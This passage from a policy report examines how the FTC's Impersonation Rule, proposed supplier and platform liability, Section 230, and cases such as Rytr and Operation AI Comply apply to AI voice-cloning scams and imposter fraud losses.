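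Even under § 461.5, the careless company might have owed only refunds, because the stricter knowledge test for civil penalties would still have applied.

### Section 230 and cloned voices

TechFreedom's other main objection was based on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service loses this protection if it helps develop the unlawful content.

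Szóka and Jung described how courts decide whether Section 230 protects a service. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court protected a flat-sharing website from liability for what users wrote in an "additional comments" box, because the site had not encouraged anything discriminatory there. In *Accusearch* (2009), another appeals court refused protection to a company that had paid researchers to obtain confidential records and then sold them. Szóka and Jung thought a chatbot that rearranges text from the web might resemble the comments box. They criticised the FTC for not asking about Section 230, and knew of no case in which a service had lost its protection merely because it should have known about unlawful material.

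But voice cloning software is not much like a comments box, because it supplies the voice that convinces the victim, even though the user supplies the recording and usually the script. Szóka and Jung conceded that audio deepfakes might fall outside Section 230 in some cases. By September 2025, TechFreedom's *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025) was arguing, under the heading "Section 230 Does not Protect Generative AI Services", that the law does not block consumer protection cases where an AI tool is at least partly responsible for developing the content.

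EPIC had taken much the same view in 2024, but it still advised the FTC to state that if a court struck down part of the rule, or its application to some companies, the rest would survive. For cloning tools, the objection was probably more likely to cause delay and litigation than to defeat the proposal.

### The FTC drops suppliers and hears about individuals

In December 2024, the FTC announced a hearing on the supplemental proposal. In the same notice, it said it would not proceed with § 461.5 "at this time". Its only stated reason was "further consideration".

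The decision removed the need for cross-examination at the hearing. Opponents had asked the FTC to resolve a list of disputed facts, and the Consumer Technology Association had asked to cross-examine witnesses, but the FTC concluded that every disputed fact on the list concerned § 461.5. It invited nine organisations to speak for 15 minutes each on § 461.4. The online hearing took place on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration, and the FTC did not finish the ban on impersonating individuals before the administration changed.

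The FTC does not appear to have adopted § 461.4 since, or to have formally withdrawn the proposal. Truth in Advertising's timeline of the proceeding ends with the hearing. The FTC had also proposed adding individuals to the rule's title, but in September 2026 it was still calling it the Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses. So the less controversial half of the proposals has stalled too, and a scammer who poses as somebody's grandson still does not break the rule.

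The FTC can still pursue a toolmaker under section 5 without § 461.5, as it did in its 2024 case against the AI writing service Rytr.

### Advertising and the 2026 advance notice

On September 24, 2026, the FTC asked in an advance notice whether it should update the Impersonation Rule, or take other action, to deal with platforms' role in promoting scams. The notice included no draft wording, and comments were due by November 30.

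The FTC is concerned about advertising optimisation. An advertiser typically uploads an ad, sets a budget and chooses a goal such as clicks or sales. The platform's software then predicts which users are most likely to respond and shows them the ad. Scammers posing as a bank can buy the same service as a real bank, and if older people respond most, the software may show the ad to more of them. The FTC wrote in the notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate. It also complained that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", as quoted in Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

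Khan and EPIC had made a similar argument about toolmakers, that the company between the scammer and the victim can stop the fraud more easily than the victim can, and earns money if it doesn't. Although a cloning company may see a recording and a script, the argument is stronger for platforms in one respect, because they select the people who will see the scam.

WSB-TV (2026) reported that the FTC had not brought a case against Google or Meta over online scams. The FTC's Christopher Mufarrige told the station that the subject would be one of the agency's top priorities for the rest of the year. Google replied that in the previous year it had caught more than 99% of ads that broke its policies before anyone saw them. However, Google cannot count the violations it never detected, and a platform that handles billions of ads can miss many even if it catches 99%.

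The FTC has some support in Congress. The *SCAM Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senator Ruben Gallego, cites FTC data showing that 70% of people who reported being contacted by a scammer through social media had lost money. According to the bill's findings, courts have given platforms a "sweeping immunity" that Congress never intended.

### Section 230 again, with more force

Section 230 is a much bigger obstacle to a platform rule than it was to § 461.5, because a platform usually did not make the scam ad. According to TechFreedom's *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*, published on December 1, 2026, the FTC argues that the law protects only passive hosting. On this reading, the law does not protect a platform for recommending or promoting someone else's content.

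The FTC relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about what to show users as the platforms' own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that recommendations are therefore the platform's own content, which Section 230 does not cover. TechFreedom draws the opposite conclusion from *Moody*. It argues that publishers have always chosen what to promote, and that Section 230 protects publishers. It adds that the statute's definitions expressly include services that pick, filter and organise content. It also says that all but one of the appeals courts to decide the question have disagreed with the FTC's reading.

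TechFreedom also notes that the Supreme Court declined to adopt similar theories in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The case supports TechFreedom less than it suggests, because the Court decided it on other grounds and did not interpret Section 230. Still, the FTC is relying on a minority view, and judges would not have to accept its interpretation.

Berin Szóka, TechFreedom's president, warned that if people could sue over recommendations, "even the biggest platforms would go under". A rule limited to impersonation ads would be unlikely to do that, but if courts accepted the FTC's reading of Section 230, people could use it to sue over recommendations of every kind. The FTC could reduce this risk by relying on narrower features of paid advertising, such as the fact that platforms accept money to find an audience.

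Other commenters wanted limits. According to Targeted News Service, the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, asked for liability based on knowledge and for a safe harbour, which would protect platforms that meet certain conditions, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance warned against undermining Section 230. A coalition of small sellers called the FTC's definition of platforms too broad. The dispute over knowledge in § 461.5 has returned, this time about platforms. A platform that keeps running an ad impersonating a bank after the real bank has reported it is in much the same position as the cloning company that ignored three victims.

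### What a platform rule might leave out

The FTC is targeting advertising. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) mentions neither toolmakers nor § 461.4 in its summary of the announcement. A rule of this kind could affect the use of cloned voices in scammers' video ads, but it would not affect their use in phone calls.

Adding platforms to the existing rule without other changes might also leave out many ads that use a celebrity's cloned voice to sell fake goods, a scam Khan warned about in 2024. The rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, and a celebrity is not a government and is usually not acting as a business's officer. Adopting § 461.4 would largely solve this problem, and the FTC has already held the hearing.

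If a platform rule took as long as the original Impersonation Rule, which met almost no opposition, it would take effect around the end of 2028.

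## Enforcement under the Impersonation Rule and Operation AI Comply

The FTC has used the Impersonation Rule mainly against companies selling debt relief, health insurance and get-rich schemes. None of its published summaries of these cases mentions a cloned voice. Four of the five cases in Operation AI Comply were against companies that exaggerated what AI could do for their customers. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

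### Posing as the Education Department and the IRS

The FTC brought one of its first cases under the rule against Panda Benefit Services in June 2024, two months after the rule took effect. According to the FTC's case summaries, the company allegedly pretended to be affiliated with the US Department of Education, sold borrowers loan forgiveness that did not exist and took more than $20.3 million. In May 2025, the FTC announced that the company and its owners would have to leave the debt relief industry permanently and hand over all their assets. A similar case against Superior Servicing took longer. A federal court temporarily halted that scheme in November 2024, but the FTC then added five more companies and two people to its complaint, and the last orders came in June 2026.

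American Tax Service allegedly posed as the IRS and other agencies, threatened people over their tax debts and collected tens of millions of dollars. The FTC and the state of Nevada sued in October 2025. To settle, the defendants agreed to give up cash and assets worth nearly $10 million. The proposed order also forbids them to impersonate individuals, which the Impersonation Rule still does not prohibit.

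The July 2025 case against Accelerated Debt Settlement most resembles the bank-fraud calls that voice cloning could make more convincing. The company allegedly posed as banks, credit card issuers and government agencies in letters, online ads and phone calls. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the company promised to cut people's debts by up to 75% and charged illegal advance fees of up to $10,000. A court halted the operation and froze its assets.

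In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases and got domain registrars to take down 13 sites posing as the agency. By June 2026, it counted a dozen cases and over $70 million in redress. On October 29, it raised the totals to 14 cases, more than $80 million in redress and 19 fake FTC sites (Mendoza, 2026, *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers*). *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the same figures for money and websites, counted from 2024.

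Probably not all of that money resulted from the rule. In the Accelerated case, for example, the FTC also alleged violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which already allowed it to seek refunds and penalties.

### Why the defendants did not clone voices

The full complaints may contain details that the summaries omit, but the FTC would probably have publicised a case built on a cloned voice. The defendants had little need for voice cloning, since a salesperson with a script can make a company selling fake loan forgiveness seem connected to the Education Department. These companies also had offices and bank accounts, which made them easier to sue than an anonymous caller.

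Many phone scammers are abroad. "We cannot overstate how big an overseas problem this is for us," the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April 2026, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026). The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) explains why suing them is hard. Collecting evidence in another country can mean hiring foreign lawyers and asking a foreign court for help, which the court may refuse. Many countries also refuse to enforce judgments that include civil penalties, so the FTC may be unable to collect the penalties that are one of the Impersonation Rule's main advantages.

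The FTC has therefore prioritized action against companies that give foreign scammers access to American customers. In 2025, the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims that it had collected money for tech-support scammers in Cyprus. The FTC has also sent more than 30 warning letters to internet phone companies that let illegal calls from abroad into the US network. Khan and EPIC had made nearly the same argument for pursuing AI toolmakers, but the FTC has been much more reluctant to apply it to them.

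### The five cases in Operation AI Comply

The FTC announced the five cases in Operation AI Comply on September 25, 2024, although it had already sued FBA Machine in June. It described the cases as follows.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the FTC obtained |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one | $193,000, a warning to past subscribers and a ban on unsupported claims that it can replace professionals |
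| Ascend Ecom | Promised large incomes from AI-powered online stores and defrauded customers of at least $25 million | A court temporarily halted the business and appointed a receiver |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for up to $35,000, with no evidence for its earnings claims | A court temporarily halted the business and appointed a receiver |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from stores that used AI software and cost customers more than $15.9 million | A court temporarily halted the business and appointed a receiver |
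| Rytr | Supplied a tool that wrote false reviews | A ban on selling review-writing services, later cancelled |

In the three online-store cases, AI was little more than a sales pitch, and customers would have lost just as much if the sellers had promised them expert consultants. DoNotPay did sell an AI product, but its alleged offence, exaggerating what the product could do, was also an old one. For instance, it claimed that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. All five commissioners supported these four cases. The FTC finalized its order against DoNotPay in January 2025.

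Of the five cases, Rytr is the most relevant to voice fraud. False claims about AI harm the people who buy the product, but Rytr's customers got what they paid for, and the possible victims were shoppers who had never heard of the company. A voice-cloning company is in the same position when its customer defrauds a stranger.

### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 functions for writing text such as emails and song lyrics. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". A user entered a product name or a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool wrote up to three versions of a review. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited text with all the functions.

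The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out the case against Rytr's review-writing tool and includes both dissents. The reviews it generated contained specific details that the user had not supplied, so anyone who posted one unchanged would almost certainly be publishing something false. The FTC charged Rytr with providing the means to deceive. It also charged Rytr with an unfair practice, because a flood of fake reviews would harm shoppers and honest competitors. Rytr agreed to a 20-year order that banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, but did not require it to pay anything.

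The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republicans, objected that the FTC had not identified any review written with Rytr that anyone had posted. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use them to write lies. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court had allowed Sony to sell because it had substantial lawful uses, even though people could use it to infringe copyright. He also warned that punishing a company for making a writing tool threatened free speech.

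Holyoak's dissent focused on the unfairness charge, which she thought did not account for the tool's benefits. She argued that even an inaccurate draft could help an honest reviewer. For example, someone reviewing dog shampoo might read an invented remark about shedding, realise that their own dog was shedding more than before, and correct the draft to say so.

The pencil comparison is unfair in one respect, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, could make up details about a product the user had never tried. The dissenters were right that the majority had not shown any actual deception, but the usage figures were more suspicious than they acknowledged. The FTC found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, though Holyoak noted that the complaint did not specify the period. Even if these subscribers had used the tool from its launch until the FTC's announcement and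 always requested three versions, each would have averaged between two and three requests a day. It is hard to imagine many honest customers doing that. The majority could have argued that Rytr should have known what these subscribers were doing, but did not.

### The FTC cancels its own order

The FTC made the order final on December 16, 2024, again over the two Republicans' dissents. President Trump took office the next month and Ferguson became chairman. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past FTC orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners listed on the new order, voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order.

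The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the original complaint had not described a violation of section 5, and that an order not based on a violation burdened AI development without protecting anyone. The FTC relied on no new evidence about Rytr and largely adopted the reasoning of the two dissents. Because Rytr had agreed to the cancellation, nobody had to argue for keeping the original order.

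The FTC did not reject supplier liability altogether. It listed three situations in which a company may be liable for providing the means to deceive:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive. A product with a legitimate use for consumers does not qualify.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use the product to violate section 5.

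The third situation closely resembles § 461.5, which the FTC had dropped a year earlier, but it is clearer that the relevant fraud is that of the particular person the company supplies. But without § 461.5, recovering money from a supplier is still slow.

### What this means for a voice-cloning company

A company that sells ordinary voice cloning is probably safe from FTC action as long as it has no warning about a particular customer. Its product has legitimate uses, and the FTC now accepts that possible misuse is not enough to establish a violation. Heavy use may not be enough either, since the FTC found Rytr's usage figures insufficient without an allegation that the company knew, or should have known, that customers were deceiving people. The FTC could much more easily challenge a tool for imitating IRS officials, an example Khan gave, as inherently deceptive.

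The company's legal position changes once victims complain about a particular account. The FTC's example of supplier knowledge was *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its trademark to a business that misled buyers about who made the clocks it sold. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, notes that the clockmaker knew about the deception from complaints. A cloning company that ignored victims' letters about one customer would be in much the same position. The FTC could also argue that the company's conduct was unfair, and victims' documented losses would supply the evidence of harm missing from the Rytr case. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to insist on such evidence (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

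The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) has asked the FTC to act against Speechify, a voice cloning company. *CFA Complaint Against Speechify for Facilitating AI Voice Cloning Impersonation Scams* (2026), prepared with UCLA law students, accuses the company of unfair and deceptive practices because its service has almost no safeguards against impersonation. Ben Winters of the CFA said the company did "almost nothing to verify consent or prevent abuse".

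The complaint went to the FTC and state attorneys general in July 2026, but it does not oblige any of them to act. The current FTC is unlikely to find it sufficient if it rests on missing safeguards and foreseeable misuse. Evidence that Speechify ignored warnings about an identifiable scammer would make it much stronger. State attorneys general can apply their own consumer protection laws and do not have to share the FTC's view of Rytr.

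### AI cases since 2025

The new leadership has continued to bring cases about false claims, which is consistent with Ferguson's earlier position. He supported the DoNotPay settlement on the same day he opposed the one with Rytr.

In August 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to sue Air AI, which had sold small businesses a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff (FTC, 2025). According to Mufarrige, the FTC alleged that buyers did not make the promised profits or even recover what they had paid. In 2026, the FTC took action against CMG over its AI advertising services. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the proposed orders would forbid misrepresentations about how CMG collects voice data and whether people have consented. The CMG case concerns marketing claims, not voice cloning.

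The case against Workado matters more for voice fraud, although it concerned written text. Workado advertised that its detector could recognise AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. The FTC alleged that in the company's own tests, the detector was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic text, about the same as chance. The agency issued its final order in August 2025. A company that sells voice-clone detectors using an accuracy figure it cannot support would risk a similar case, and its customers could suffer much more harm from wrongly trusting a phone call than from misjudging a piece of text.

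The FTC has also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information for a study of chatbots that act as companions to children. Mufarrige presented the study as a way to examine possible harms without holding back a young industry. The study fits the agency's general approach since 2025, which is to sue companies that lie about AI but be much more cautious about taking action over how other people use it.

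### Losses to imposters

Reported losses to imposter scams have continued to rise while the FTC enforces the rule. According to the FTC, people reported losing $2.95 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. The agency received more than 1 million reports of these scams in 2025, making them the most reported type of fraud for the ninth year in a row (FTC, 2026).

People lost nearly $1 billion of the $3.5 billion to business imposters and about $920 million to government imposters. The other $1.6 billion or so presumably includes losses to romance scammers and fake relatives, whom the rule does not cover. The $80 million that the FTC has obtained since 2024 is about 4% of what people reported losing to business and government imposters in 2025 alone.

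Losses might have risen even faster without the rule, so these figures do not prove that it failed. One rough test is to compare scams the rule covers with scams it does not. Between 2024 and 2025, reported losses to business and government imposters grew by roughly 15%, while reported losses to other imposters grew by more than 20%. This is slightly encouraging, but the figures are rounded and the gap is small. The two groups also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of a wave of text messages about unpaid road tolls.

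Complaints are also a poor measure of fraud in general. In its 2026 testimony, the FTC cited research showing that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FTC estimated that, including unreported cases, fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $12.5 billion in reported losses. If a publicity campaign persuaded more victims to complain, reported losses would rise even if scammers were stealing less. A few very large losses can also move the total, and the FTC attributes much of the recent growth to people who lost $100,000 or more.

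The data are even less useful for measuring the role of AI. The FTC's published figures group fraud by scam type, contact method and payment method, and do not give a share for AI. Text messages were the most commonly reported form of contact in 2025, so many scams began without anyone hearing a voice. Even victims of phone scams may mistake a cloned voice for a human impression, or the reverse. To estimate how many calls used cloned voices, the FTC would need recordings of a representative sample, but few people record a call they believe is from a relative.
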